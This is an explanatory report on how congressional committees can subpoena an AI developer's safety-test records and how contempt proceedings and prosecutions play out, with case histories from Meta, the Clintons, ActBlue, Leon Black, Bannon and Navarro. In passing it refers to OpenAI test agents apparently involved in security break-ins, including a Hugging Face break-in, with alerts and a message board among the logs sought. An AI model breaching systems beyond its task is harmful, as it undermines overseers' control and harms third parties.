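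If a court did apply the privilege to Congress, OpenAI would have to show that a committee doesn't need the GPT-5.6 Sol logs to decide how to regulate such tests, even though nobody else has a full set. It would probably lose that argument, and could reasonably hope for conditions on the disclosure at most. The *Exxon* court refused to impose conditions on a committee, so a judge would first have to decide that *Mazars* had changed the law. A company that withheld everything while it waited for such a ruling would risk prosecution, and *Navarro* increased that risk.

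A trade secret claim is more useful in negotiations, because committees treat it much as a judge would. They weigh their need for the information against the harm disclosure might cause, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The risk of publication

A committee that reads a trade secret in private does the owner little harm. If the committee publishes it, competitors can use it and the owner can't make it secret again.

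The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress, so outsiders cannot use it to get a developer's documents from a committee. But House rules make a committee's records the property of the House and generally give every member access to them. A House committee must vote before it releases evidence from a closed session. Documents that a company sends to the committee outside a closed session don't automatically get that protection, so the chair may be able to release them without a vote.

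The House Oversight Committee's investigation of drug prices shows how much confidential business information a committee can make public. Between 2019 and 2021 it collected more than 1.5 million pages of internal documents from pharmaceutical companies, and it subpoenaed AbbVie, the maker of the arthritis drug Humira. Its public reports reproduced internal material on how the companies set prices and delayed competition. Companies normally guard such material closely, but the committee published it because it was the subject of the inquiry. A committee investigating why OpenAI's safeguards failed would have the same reason to quote from an internal safety review.

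The Speech or Debate Clause broadly protects members of Congress when they publish information. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court held that he could not be questioned in court about the meeting, but that the clause did not protect his arrangement with a private publisher. A member who read out OpenAI's filtering rules at a hearing would have the same protection from a lawsuit.

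*Doe v. McMillan* (1973) limited legal immunity for distributing congressional reports. A House committee had published a report on the public schools of Washington, D.C., that included absence lists, test papers and disciplinary records naming individual pupils. Their parents sued. The Supreme Court held that the members, their staff and the committee's consultants were immune for gathering the material, writing the report and voting to publish it. The officials who printed and distributed the report were not immune if they sent it to the general public more widely than Congress's work required. The parents eventually lost because the lower courts found that the officials had not done so.

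In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court also held that the clause did not protect a senator's press releases and newsletters. A chair who announced a developer's secret in a press release would therefore be more exposed to a lawsuit than one who disclosed it at a hearing. It is less clear how a court would treat staff who post a report on a committee's website, since *McMillan* dealt with printed copies.

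These exceptions help a company less than they appear to. Since 1988, federal law has generally made the United States the defendant when someone sues a federal employee, including one who works for Congress, over harm done on the job. The government can then raise its own defenses, including one for discretionary decisions. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit let a drug company sue over secrets that regulators had posted online, because a statute left the regulators no discretion to publish them. A developer would have trouble finding a similar statute that bound a committee.

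Preventing publication would be even harder. *Ashland Oil* and *Exxon* suggest that a court might stop an agency from giving secrets to a committee that plainly intended to publish them. In *Owens-Corning*, however, the D.C. Circuit read *McMillan* to mean that once Congress has the information, a court can't block a disclosure that serves a valid legislative purpose.

### A claim for taken property

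The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides, and sued when Congress changed the law to let the agency use the data to review competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public.

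The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, and the government would owe it compensation for breaking the guarantee. Monsanto had no such guarantee for data submitted before or after those years, so it had no claim. Even for the protected data, the Court would not stop the disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

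An AI developer could not bring a takings claim merely because a committee obtained its trade secrets. The insulation makers in *Owens-Corning* argued that their secrets lost value as soon as the companies lost sole control of them. The court called this speculation and repeated that a transfer to Congress is not a taking.

If the committee published the secrets, the developer would have a real but uncertain claim against the United States. It could argue that Monsanto chose to submit its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, whereas a subpoena gives the recipient no choice. It could also cite a 2002 decision in which the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. The comparison is fair for a detailed list of training data. The government would answer that no law had promised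 the developer confidentiality and that everyone knows committees publish what they find. It might also argue that the Speech or Debate Clause bars any court from reviewing the committee's decision to publish.

A written promise of confidentiality from the committee would strengthen the claim, but only if the committee had the authority to bind the government, which is doubtful. A developer that won would receive only money, probably years later, and would have to prove what the secret had been worth. xAI's challenge to the California law includes a takings claim, and a ruling on it could help define when training data counts as property, but would not decide whether Congress owes anything for publishing that data.

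### How companies and committees compromise

Because the law gives companies little protection for trade secrets against a congressional subpoena, they negotiate for it. Judge Wald observed in her *Owens-Corning* dissent that negotiations over how to comply are common even after Congress issues a subpoena.

The simplest compromise is redaction. OpenAI could black out test questions and source code but leave the agents' actions, the times and the alerts. The committee would want a way to check that the company had not also removed embarrassing passages. In the 1970s, the House subcommittee that Moss chaired also subpoenaed AT&T's records of national security wiretaps. The Justice Department offered edited memoranda, and the two sides fought over how the subcommittee's staff could compare them with the originals. A committee could ask OpenAI to explain each deletion and have committee staff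 compare a sample of the redacted logs with the full versions. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which allows only narrow redactions, could serve as a starting point.

A company can also show documents without handing over copies. FTC lawyers inspected the insulation makers' disputed papers at the offices of the companies' attorneys before deciding how to treat them. For a large set of logs, the developer might provide a room with an offline computer that holds the files. The staff could search everything there and ask for copies of only the entries they needed.

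Some agreements restrict review to a few named staff members from each party. This reduces the chance of a leak and makes one easier to trace. But the staff work for members, who may insist on reading anything important. And once a House committee takes possession of files, it can't easily keep them from other House members. Inspection at the company's offices avoids the second problem because the committee never holds the files.

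The company usually sends its documents with a letter that identifies the trade secrets, asks the committee to keep them confidential, and requests notice before any release. Such a letter rarely binds the committee, and a new chair may not feel obliged to follow it. It is still worth sending because the staff can use it to see which passages would do real damage if released, and because it helps the company show later that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. A company that sent its training recipe to Congress unmarked would weaken its own claim against a competitor that obtained it.

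The committee also benefits from these arrangements because it usually gets the documents sooner than it would through contempt. It should refuse any agreement that lets the developer decide what goes into the final report. If the committee instead promises ten days' notice before publishing, the developer can argue for specific deletions, but the committee still decides.

### How courts handle training data

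Copyright suits provide a detailed model for inspecting a developer's most sensitive records. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman, wanted to find out whether its training data contained their books. The two sides agreed that OpenAI would put the data on a secured computer without internet access at its offices. Reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log, and they could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers into the room. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

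*The New York Times* inspected training data in its suit against OpenAI. In November 2024, it told the court that its lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data on two virtual machines (separate computing environments) OpenAI had set up. OpenAI's engineers erased search results from one of the machines, apparently by accident. They recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, so the newspaper had to redo a good deal of the work.

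In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that could identify users. OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The logs were customers' conversations, not records of safety tests, but the order weakens any claim that it is impractical for a developer to produce logs in bulk.

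A committee could adopt most of these terms for the GPT-5.6 Sol logs. It would need staff or consultants who could search the files, because a lawyer without programming skills would find very little in a reading room. It should also insist on keeping its own backup of its searches, given what happened to the *Times*.

If a plaintiff's lawyer leaks training data in breach of a protective order, the judge can fine the lawyer or remove them from the case, but nobody outside Congress can punish a member for disclosing the same data at a hearing. OpenAI's acceptance of inspection in court shows that inspection is feasible, but the company could reasonably say that it took less risk there than it would with Congress.

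### When disclosure might be dangerous

A developer may also say that the records would help someone do harm. An evaluation log might contain a working attack on software that its maker hasn't yet repaired, or a model's advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. This concern is separate from commercial value, since the software flaw may be very useful to a criminal even if it is worthless to OpenAI's competitors. Disclosing OpenAI's data recipe, which may be very valuable, might harm only OpenAI.

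A private company has no privilege to withhold information from Congress merely because disclosure would be dangerous. It also cannot classify its own files, because only the executive branch can classify information. But if OpenAI had tested a model for the government with classified material, it could not lawfully give the results to people who lacked permission to see them, and the committee would have to deal with the agency that classified them.

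Congress already handles secrets far more sensitive than most in a developer's logs. Each chamber has a security office and a manual on protecting information and giving staff access to classified material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). The rules vary among committees. A committee could choose to store unclassified but dangerous logs under similar conditions, but the rules for classified material would not apply automatically.

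Developers still have reason to worry about theft. In November 2025 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, confirmed that hackers had broken into its network. The security objection is much stronger for a model's weights than for logs, because a thief could run the weights without the developer's safeguards.

Dangerous passages make up a small part of most logs. OpenAI could remove the exact code of an attack and still show that its agents used one, when they did so and whether anyone noticed. If the committee needed the code itself, an expert could read it at the company's offices without taking a copy. For software flaws, the objection also weakens with time, because the code is much less dangerous once the maker has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the update.

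## The contempt vote and the bargaining around it

A committee's contempt vote only asks the full House or Senate to act, so the person who refused the subpoena can still settle before the full chamber votes. Mark Zuckerberg settled just before a committee vote, and Bill and Hillary Clinton settled just after one. The investor Leon Black did not settle, and the House referred him to prosecutors in September 2026. A company that has produced some documents is harder to punish than a person who refuses outright, so an AI developer would probably hand over some records and bargain over the rest.

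### From objection to certification

Before asking for a contempt vote, the chair has to answer the recipient's objections. In *Quinn v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because the committee had never clearly told the witness that it rejected his objection and still wanted an answer. Chairs therefore usually reply in writing, give their reasons and set a final deadline. If OpenAI withheld the GPT-5.6 Sol logs as trade secrets, the chair would need to expressly reject that claim before the vote.

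The committee's staff then drafts a contempt report. The House Oversight Committee's draft on Bill Clinton, *Resolution Recommending That the House of Representatives Find Former President* (2026), is about 20 pages long. It recounts five months of negotiation and answers his objections in turn, including his claims that the subpoena had no legislative purpose and that the committee only wanted to embarrass him. Members debate the report at a public meeting, and a majority vote sends it to the full chamber.

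The full chamber also decides by simple majority. In the House, the Speaker largely controls when the vote happens. In the Senate, opponents can usually prolong the debate unless 60 senators vote to end it, so a contempt resolution there normally needs support from both parties.

If the resolution passes, the presiding officer certifies the committee's report to the US attorney in Washington, who can take the case to a grand jury. The Speaker can't certify a case just because a committee asks. In December 1964 three peace activists refused to testify in private before the House Un-American Activities Committee. The House was not in session, so Speaker John McCormack certified their cases without a vote. The D.C. Circuit reversed their convictions in 1966 because McCormack had wrongly believed the law gave him no choice, and nobody outside the committee had reviewed its accusations.

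### What a committee vote achieves

A committee's contempt vote is a recommendation to the full House. It does not authorize an arrest, a prosecution or a lawsuit, and it does not change the recipient's legal duty to obey the subpoena. If the full House never takes up the recommendation, the recommendation lapses when that Congress ends.

A committee vote makes public the committee's account of the refusal and forces its members to take a position. It also brings a floor vote closer, which may be enough to make the subpoena's recipient settle. President Joe Biden's son Hunter refused to give a closed-door deposition in December 2023 and offered to testify in public instead. Two House committees voted for contempt on 10 January 2024. Two days later, his lawyers said he would obey a new subpoena. House leaders called off the floor vote, and he gave the deposition on 28 February.

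The chair also has reasons to settle. A floor vote takes the chamber's time and makes members from competitive districts take a public position. If it fails, other subpoena recipients will take the committee's threats less seriously. The House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt in 2024 by 216 votes to 207, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Justice Department won't bring charges against Attorney General Garland for contempt*. If five supporters had voted no, the resolution would have failed.

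### Zuckerberg and the Clintons settle

In February 2023, Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed the chief executives of Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon for documents about how they moderated online content. By July he was threatening Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with contempt. Meta replied that it had delivered more than 50,000 pages and made current and former employees available for interviews (Amiri, 2023, *House Republicans want to hold Mark Zuckerberg in contempt*). Jordan wanted more of the company's internal messages, especially those about pressure from the Biden administration, and scheduled a committee vote for 27 July.

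The vote did not take place. Jordan suspended the contempt effort after Meta gave the committee more internal documents and promised to cooperate, but he said he could revive it. He began publishing extracts from Meta's emails the same day.

Jordan had good reason to take the documents. The Republicans had only a few votes to spare in the House, and Amiri reported that the full House could not vote before the fall. After a vote, a Justice Department under a Democratic president would have decided whether to prosecute. Giving up a few more emails was also better for Zuckerberg than months of news coverage about a possible crime.

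Jordan had addressed the subpoena to Zuckerberg, so Zuckerberg personally faced the threat of contempt, even though the documents belonged to Meta. A committee that wanted OpenAI's logs could put the same pressure on Sam Altman.

The Clintons' dispute with the House Oversight Committee was about testimony. Chairman James Comer had subpoenaed ten people about Jeffrey Epstein on the same day in August 2025. He excused seven after they stated in writing that they knew nothing relevant or had serious health problems. The Clintons said that they too had given the committee the little information they had, and accused Comer of enforcing his subpoenas selectively. Comer answered that Bill Clinton had spent a lot of time with Epstein. In a January 2026 letter refusing to testify, the Clintons called the inquiry "legally invalid" and the contempt process "literally designed to result in our imprisonment"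 (Groves, 2026, *Clintons refuse to comply with congressional subpoena to testify in Epstein probe*).

When the committee voted on 21 January, nine Democrats supported contempt for Bill Clinton and three for Hillary Clinton. In early February, as the House prepared to vote, the Clintons agreed to give recorded depositions, which they did at the end of the month. The full House never voted on contempt (NPR, *Committee investigating Epstein holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress*, 2026).

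The Clintons had more reason than Zuckerberg to fear prosecution. The Justice Department answered to Donald Trump, their longtime political opponent, and the Democratic votes made it harder to dismiss the case as partisan. Comer got sworn testimony from both Clintons without having to win a floor vote.

### ActBlue and Leon Black hold out

ActBlue, which processes donations to Democratic candidates, has withheld disputed documents by claiming privilege. Three Republican-led House committees have been investigating whether it does enough to block illegal donations from foreigners. In July 2025 they subpoenaed its communications about alleged staff misconduct, retaliation against whistleblowers and departures from its legal department. In October ActBlue's lawyer said it had produced all relevant documents that were not privileged.

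On 2 April 2026 *The New York Times* described documents that the committees had never received. They included the resignation letter of Aaron Ting, ActBlue's former interim general counsel, and a message in which another ActBlue lawyer alleged he had faced retaliation for reporting misconduct. Jordan and Bryan Steil, who chairs the House Administration Committee, demanded the missing material by 28 April. A Republican aide said the strongest options were holding the chief executive, Regina Wallace-Jones, in contempt and making ActBlue's leaders testify, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress mulls compelling testimony from ActBlue leadership* (2026).

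On 5 June ActBlue gave the committees a privilege log of 422 documents, claiming that every one was entirely privileged. Five days later Wallace-Jones appeared before Steil's committee but invoked the Fifth Amendment, according to Roll Call's *ActBlue CEO invokes Fifth Amendment to lawmakers* (2026). *House Committees Threaten ActBlue With Contempt Charge to Gain 400 Documents* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the three chairs called the privilege claim "implausible," demanded the documents by 26 June and threatened to use "all available mechanisms." ActBlue replied that it had been producing documents for months and would keep protecting confidential legal advice.

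As far as is publicly known, none of the committees has since voted on contempt or obtained the 422 documents. The chairs had the votes in committee, and Republicans ran the Justice Department. But courts have not settled whether Congress must respect attorney-client privilege, so the outcome of a prosecution would have been uncertain. ActBlue also gains from delay, because the House subpoenas will probably expire on 3 January and the Democrats who take over the committees have little reason to pursue the organization that processes their donations.

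Leon Black had much less political support. Black, a co-founder of the private equity firm Apollo Global Management, had paid Epstein more than $158 million, according to the contempt report described in Roll Call's *Oversight panel recommends holding billionaire Leon Black in contempt* (2026). He sat for a voluntary interview with the House Oversight Committee on 26 June 2026, but would not answer questions about nondisclosure agreements and left early. The committee served him with two subpoenas during the interview, one for the agreements and one for sworn testimony.

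Black produced one agreement. In a letter dated 18 August, Comer threatened to use contempt if Black withheld the rest or missed his 3 September deposition, according to Shalev's *COMER THREATENS LEON BLACK WITH CONTEMPT* (2026). Black skipped the deposition and sued Comer and the committee that day to block the subpoenas. Comer told reporters that Black was the first of the powerful people in the Epstein inquiry to do so, according to NPR's *Leon Black defies subpoena to testify in Epstein inquiry* (2026). Five weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit had rejected a similar suit by Ralph de la Torre against a Senate committee.

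After Black's refusal, MyJoyOnline reported that it was unclear whether the House would be willing to hold him in contempt. His suit did not delay the contempt votes. The committee voted 41–0 for contempt on 15 September, and the full House adopted the resolution unanimously the next day, according to ABC News' *House votes to hold Leon Black in contempt of Congress* (2026). Black's lawyers called the committee's action "retaliation" for the lawsuit.

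Few members of either party would have wanted to defend secrecy agreements that might hide sexual abuse. Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, said "subpoenas are not suggestions" and urged a swift floor vote. On the day of the contempt vote, Comer introduced a bill that would let abuse survivors speak despite nondisclosure agreements. The bill makes it harder for Black to argue that the subpoenas had no legislative purpose.

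There is no public sign that prosecutors have charged Black or that he has given the committee the remaining agreements. Comer had used contempt to get the Clintons' testimony without a floor vote, but in Black's case he won the floor vote, which left prosecutors to decide whether to charge him. If they don't, the House can still sue, but it can no longer press him to settle by threatening a referral.

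### Why partial compliance is hard to punish

An executive who skips a hearing she was ordered to attend has plainly disobeyed the committee. Disobedience is harder to establish when the committee demands documents, because companies usually produce them in batches over several months. If the committee complains about a gap, the company can say that it is still searching or offer to discuss the terms. Contempt is a crime only if the failure to comply is deliberate, so a record of searches, deliveries and offers may help the company's defense.

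The committee also has to know what is missing. The House committees could name Ting's resignation letter only because a newspaper had obtained it. The press has likewise reported the two OpenAI employees' warnings, so a committee could request them by date or author, and OpenAI could not satisfy that request with thousands of pages about something else.

ActBlue's log created another difficulty for the committees. A chair may need to reject only one argument to overcome a general refusal. But staff may need to examine claims individually, using only short descriptions, to show that a company has misused privilege across 422 documents. A developer could create even more work by redacting thousands of log entries for different reasons.

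A partial production also gives members a reason to vote against contempt. Meta's defenders could point to the 50,000 pages it had delivered. Most members will not read enough of the documents to judge whether they satisfy the subpoena, and some will prefer to give the company more time.

The contempt cases from the investigation of the January 6 attack fit this pattern. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, former Trump advisers who gave the House committee no documents or testimony, each served four months in prison, according to NPR. Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, handed over thousands of pages before refusing to testify. The House held him in contempt too, but the Justice Department did not charge him. His cooperation may have helped, but his position may have as well, because a chief of staff has a stronger claim than most advisers to immunity from congressional questioning.

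Partial compliance does not entitle a company to withhold the rest. Under the *Navarro* decision, a company that deliberately withholds one log covered by a valid subpoena could be guilty even if it has produced a thousand others. Black had given an interview and produced one agreement, but neither won him a vote. He had withheld the documents the committee cared about most.

A committee can make partial compliance less useful to a company by asking for a few important records first. In OpenAI's case, it might start with the security alerts of 27 June and 5 July 2026, the agents' message board and the employees' reported warnings, with a separate deadline for each. It could also ask a company officer to state in writing that the search was complete, since a knowingly false statement could be a crime.

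### What an AI developer has to lose

Long before any court rules, an investigation can hurt a company's reputation, take up its executives' time, and prompt state officials and regulators to open their own inquiries. Siskel, McQuaid and Le (2026), in *Corporate leaders should prepare for a new era of congressional scrutiny*, warn that this can happen even without proof of misconduct. They expect AI companies to face questions about safety and the protection of children. They are partners at a law firm that advises companies under investigation, so they have a commercial interest in stressing the danger. However, Meta's 2023 concession supports their point.

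They also say that a company that fights to limit disclosure may prolong a damaging public dispute, while one that settles quickly may hand over documents that cause trouble with regulators or in later lawsuits. For an AI developer, the choice depends largely on what the records contain. OpenAI would have little reason to risk contempt over logs that confirmed its public account of the Hugging Face break-in, but much more reason to fight to withhold an internal review that showed executives had ignored a warning.

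**A planned share offering** puts more pressure on a company to settle. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must tell investors about important risks, which could include a contempt fight over its safety records. It may also have to disclose a pending criminal case against a top executive. A committee vote doesn't start a criminal case, but investors would know that one might follow. The company might delay the sale or accept a lower price.

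This gives a committee the most leverage in the weeks before the offering, when the company most wants to avoid bad news. But the offering also makes disclosure riskier for the company, because shareholders may sue if it tells investors that its safeguards are strong and Congress then publishes an internal review that contradicts this. That risk would give the company more reason to let the committee inspect documents instead of providing copies.

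**Government contracts** add limited pressure, because a contempt vote does not bar a company from federal work. Executive agencies, not Congress, decide whether to exclude contractors for certain crimes or a serious lack of integrity, and the Trump administration would be unlikely to punish a supplier for defying a Democratic committee. But Congress controls spending and could require AI companies to share their test records as a condition of future contracts.

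Refusing would also make it harder for a developer to influence pending bills. The members who vote on contempt also vote on AI legislation, and a refusal would help those who want to make disclosure mandatory. A developer that wants something from Congress, such as a federal law overriding state AI rules, needs members' goodwill. A hostile law is less of a threat while Trump can veto it. Siskel and colleagues expect Democrats to turn to investigations partly because of that veto.

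From January, Democrats will be able to pass a contempt resolution in the House without Republican votes. Garcia, who pressed for the vote against Black, will chair the Oversight Committee. A developer could still hope to divide the parties, especially if a subpoena looked like an attack on a company close to the administration. Dividing them over the 2026 break-ins would be harder, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Andy Ogles have also demanded explanations from OpenAI.

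OpenAI would start with more support than Black had, because it has already answered some questions and can offer to negotiate. If a House committee subpoenaed the GPT-5.6 Sol logs early in 2027, the company would probably produce redacted extracts first and improve its offer as a vote approached. The committee would probably get most of the records of the agents' actions and the security alerts this way. It would have more trouble getting employees' messages about the decision to continue testing, because those could harm the company and its executives most.

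## Criminal prosecution for contempt

Deliberately defying a valid congressional subpoena is a federal crime, and an AI executive could go to jail for it even if the company's lawyers advised the refusal. But Congress depends on the Justice Department to bring the case. Since 2008 the House and Senate have referred 13 people for prosecution, and the department has charged only two of them, the former Trump advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro. Two of the others were business executives, and no contempt charge against either is publicly known. A company would probably risk a fine of at most $200,000 per charge.

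### The crime and the referral

Section 192 of title 2 of the U.S. Code covers two kinds of refusal. The first is willful default, in which a person under subpoena deliberately fails to appear or to produce papers. Prosecutors would have to rely on this provision if OpenAI withheld the GPT-5.6 Sol logs. The second is appearing but refusing to answer a question pertinent to the inquiry, which would apply to an engineer who attended a hearing but would not say who had approved the test.

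To prove a default, meaning a failure to comply with a subpoena, prosecutors must show that a chamber or an authorized committee issued the subpoena, that it concerned a matter under inquiry, and that the failure was deliberate. They can charge failure to produce documents and failure to testify as separate counts, as they did with Bannon and Navarro.

The offense is a misdemeanor. Section 192 sets a jail term of one to twelve months and a fine of $100 to $1,000, but a later law on criminal fines raised the maximum for an individual to $100,000.

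Congress made contempt a crime in 1857 after James Simonton, a newspaper reporter, refused to answer questions from a House committee investigating alleged misconduct by members. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the bill worried about refusals near the end of a session, because the House thought it could not detain a witness after it adjourned. For the next two decades, the chambers still mostly tried witnesses themselves, apparently because members thought they would not get the information once a criminal case had begun.

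Under section 194, once the presiding officer has certified a case, the US attorney has a "duty" to bring it before a grand jury. A witness who obeys the subpoena after the contempt vote can still be prosecuted, but in a few cases the House has told prosecutors that it no longer needed a prosecution because the witness had complied. In 1986 it voted to hold two New York real estate investors, Ralph and Joseph Bernstein, in contempt for refusing to discuss property linked to Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines. The brothers had claimed attorney-client privilege, but they later testified and avoided prosecution.

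### Why a lawyer's advice is no defense

Courts have read "willfully" in section 192 to mean only that the person acted intentionally. In much of federal criminal law, by contrast, acting willfully means knowing that one is breaking the law. A taxpayer who sincerely misunderstands the tax code, for example, does not willfully evade taxes.

The rule that a lawyer's advice does not excuse a deliberate refusal to answer Congress comes from the case of Harry Sinclair, the oil executive in the Teapot Dome investigation. He had refused to answer on the advice of a competent lawyer, but the trial judge would not let the jury hear about that advice. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that ruling in 1929, holding that Sinclair "was bound rightly to construe the statute" and that his mistaken view of the law did not excuse a deliberate refusal. He began a three-month jail sentence that year.

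The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to documents in 1950. Helen Bryan, who ran an organization that aided antifascist refugees, had refused to give its records to the House Un-American Activities Committee. Her lawyers had told her that the committee had no constitutional right to demand them. The Court upheld her conviction because she had intentionally failed to comply.

In *Licavoli v. United States* (1961), the defendant had failed to appear before a Senate committee and blamed his lawyer's advice. The D.C. Circuit held that a deliberate failure to comply was enough and that "evil motive" was not part of the offense.

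Navarro argued that this rule applied only to people who had relied on a lawyer, and he had consulted nobody. When the January 6 committee asked whether he would accept a subpoena by email, he answered three minutes later, "Yes. No counsel. Executive privilege." The D.C. Circuit saw no reason to treat him better than a defendant who had sought advice. It also rejected his argument that a mistake about a constitutional privilege was different, because Sinclair and Bryan had raised constitutional objections too.

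Suppose OpenAI's outside lawyers write a careful memo concluding that the company may withhold the GPT-5.6 Sol logs as trade secrets, and Sam Altman follows it. If a judge later rejects that conclusion, Altman's reliance on the memo will not be a defense. The jury may never see the memo, although the judge could consider it at sentencing.

OpenAI would have a defense if its legal objection was correct. It could also argue that its failure to comply was not deliberate. A company commits no crime if its engineers overlook a folder of logs in an honest search, or if the logs no longer existed when the subpoena arrived. But if the engineers find the folder and the company withholds it because executives think the committee has no right to see it, the company risks a court disagreeing.

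The best argument for this strict rule is that without it, almost anyone who could afford a lawyer could escape conviction by obtaining a favorable opinion. Bannon asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the rule, but the court resolved his case on other grounds, so *Licavoli* and *Navarro* still bind trial judges in Washington.

### The prosecutor's choice

Section 194 appears to require the US attorney to take the case to a grand jury. In 1940 a federal judge in Washington remarked that the law left the prosecutor "no discretion", and another made a similar remark in 1983, but neither had to decide the question. The 1966 ruling about the three peace activists suggests that the prosecutor does have discretion, because it gave the Speaker discretion despite similar mandatory language. The Congressional Research Service therefore considers the question unsettled, but notes that courts have generally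 let prosecutors decide whom to charge even where a statute seems to require a prosecution.

A ruling for Congress might not help it much. Grand jurors could decline to indict. Even if they voted to indict, a government lawyer would still have to sign the indictment, and the Fifth Circuit held in 1965 that a judge could not force a prosecutor to sign one. The Justice Department could also drop the case with a judge's permission.

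The Justice Department has long claimed this discretion. In 1982 the House held Anne Gorsuch Burford, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt for withholding documents on President Reagan's instructions. The US attorney in Washington did not take the case to a grand jury. The department argued in 1984 that Congress could not require the prosecution of an official who had followed a president's claim of executive privilege. A private company cannot claim executive privilege, but it can still benefit if a prosecutor decides not to act.

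A decision not to prosecute need not be final. Prosecutors generally have five years from the offense to bring charges. If an AI developer defied a subpoena in March 2027, prosecutors would have until March 2032, about three years into the next president's term.

### Bannon and Navarro

In September 2021, the House committee investigating the January 6 attack subpoenaed Bannon, who had left the White House in 2017. He produced no documents and missed his deposition. The House referred him for prosecution on 21 October, and a grand jury indicted him on two counts of contempt 22 days later. Shortly before trial he offered to testify, but the case went ahead. A jury convicted him on both counts on 22 July 2022, and in October the judge sentenced him to four months in prison and a $6,500 fine.

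The judge let Bannon remain free while he appealed. After the D.C. Circuit upheld his conviction in May 2024, he went to prison on 1 July, nearly three years after the subpoena, and served the full four months. The committee had ceased to exist in January 2023 without getting his testimony.

Bannon kept appealing after his release. Early in 2026, with Trump president again, the Justice Department moved to dismiss the case it had won. On 6 April the Supreme Court vacated the appellate ruling and sent the case back for the lower courts to consider the motion. The order did not reject the D.C. Circuit's reading of "willfully."

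Navarro's prosecution began similarly. He missed his deadlines in February and March 2022, the House referred him in April, and a grand jury indicted him in June. After a two-day trial in September 2023, a jury found him guilty on both counts. The judge gave him two concurrent four-month sentences. The courts refused to release him during his appeal, and he completed his sentence in July 2024.

Navarro also continued his appeal, and he returned to the White House as a trade adviser in 2025. That April the D.C. Circuit asked the government whether it wanted to defend the conviction or have the appeal dismissed. The government chose neither, and in August it asked to withdraw its brief because it no longer agreed with the previous administration's position. The judges allowed this and heard argument from Navarro's lawyer alone in December. They upheld the conviction on 21 July 2026.

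The results differed partly because the department asked to end Bannon's prosecution but only stopped defending the verdict against Navarro, who still had to show that the trial judge had made a mistake. An AI executive therefore could not assume that a change of administration would undo a conviction. Even if it did, the executive might already have served the sentence, as both men had.

### De la Torre

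Ralph de la Torre's case is the most useful recent one for predicting how prosecutors might treat a company executive. He led Steward Health Care, which operated 31 hospitals in eight states before it went bankrupt. He had never worked for a president and could not claim executive privilege. In September 2024, a Senate committee voted 20–0 to refer him for prosecution, and the full Senate approved the referral unanimously.

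Nearly two years later, the US attorney in Washington had "not yet acted", according to a letter published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026). Sanders, the committee's ranking member and an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Bill Cassidy, its Republican chairman, sent the letter to Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, on 6 August 2026, six days after de la Torre lost his lawsuit against the committee. They asked for an update by 20 August. No reply or charge has since become public.

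The Biden administration had the referral for almost four months without bringing charges, and the Trump administration had held it for more than 18 by the date of the letter. The delay alone does not show that prosecutors have rejected it. Federal agents reportedly seized de la Torre's phone in November 2024 in a separate investigation of possible fraud and corruption at Steward, and prosecutors may not want to bring a misdemeanor case while they consider more serious charges. His lawsuit might also have given them a reason to wait. They have until September 2029 to charge him for missing the hearing.

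The delay still weakens the threat of prosecution for other executives. The Senate overwhelmingly supported the referral, and de la Torre's default was easy to prove because he had received the subpoena and did not appear. A dispute over an AI developer's partial production of logs would be more complicated.

### Referrals since 2008

The table lists everyone whom the full House or Senate is known to have referred for criminal prosecution since 2008. It omits committee votes that never reached the floor and Senate votes that only authorized a lawsuit.

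| Person | Chamber vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet Miers, former White House counsel, and Joshua Bolten, White House chief of staff | House, 14 February 2008, 223–32 | Department declined both cases |
| Eric Holder, attorney general | House, 28 June 2012, 255–67 | Department declined |
| Lois Lerner, former tax official | House, 7 May 2014, 231–187 | Department declined in 2015 |
| William Barr, attorney general, and Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary | House, 17 July 2019, 230–198 | Department declined both cases |
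| Steve Bannon, former White House adviser | House, 21 October 2021, 229–202 | Convicted in 2022 and jailed in 2024; department moved to dismiss in 2026 |
| Mark Meadows, former White House chief of staff | House, 14 December 2021, 222–208 | Department declined |
| Peter Navarro, former White House adviser | House, 6 April 2022, 220–203 | Convicted in 2023 and jailed in 2024; conviction upheld in 2026 |
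| Dan Scavino, former White House aide | Same vote as Navarro | Department declined |
| Merrick Garland, attorney general | House, 12 June 2024, 216–207 | Department declined |
| Ralph de la Torre, hospital executive | Senate, 25 September 2024, unanimous | No charge by August 2026 |
| Leon Black, investor | House, 16 September 2026, unanimous | No charge publicly known |

The low rate of prosecution, two out of 13 referrals, is a poor guide to the risk for private companies. Six of the nine people whose cases the department declined were officials of the administration then in power, or had just left it, and had withheld information on the president's behalf. Meadows and Scavino could argue that their close work with a former president made them immune from having to testify.

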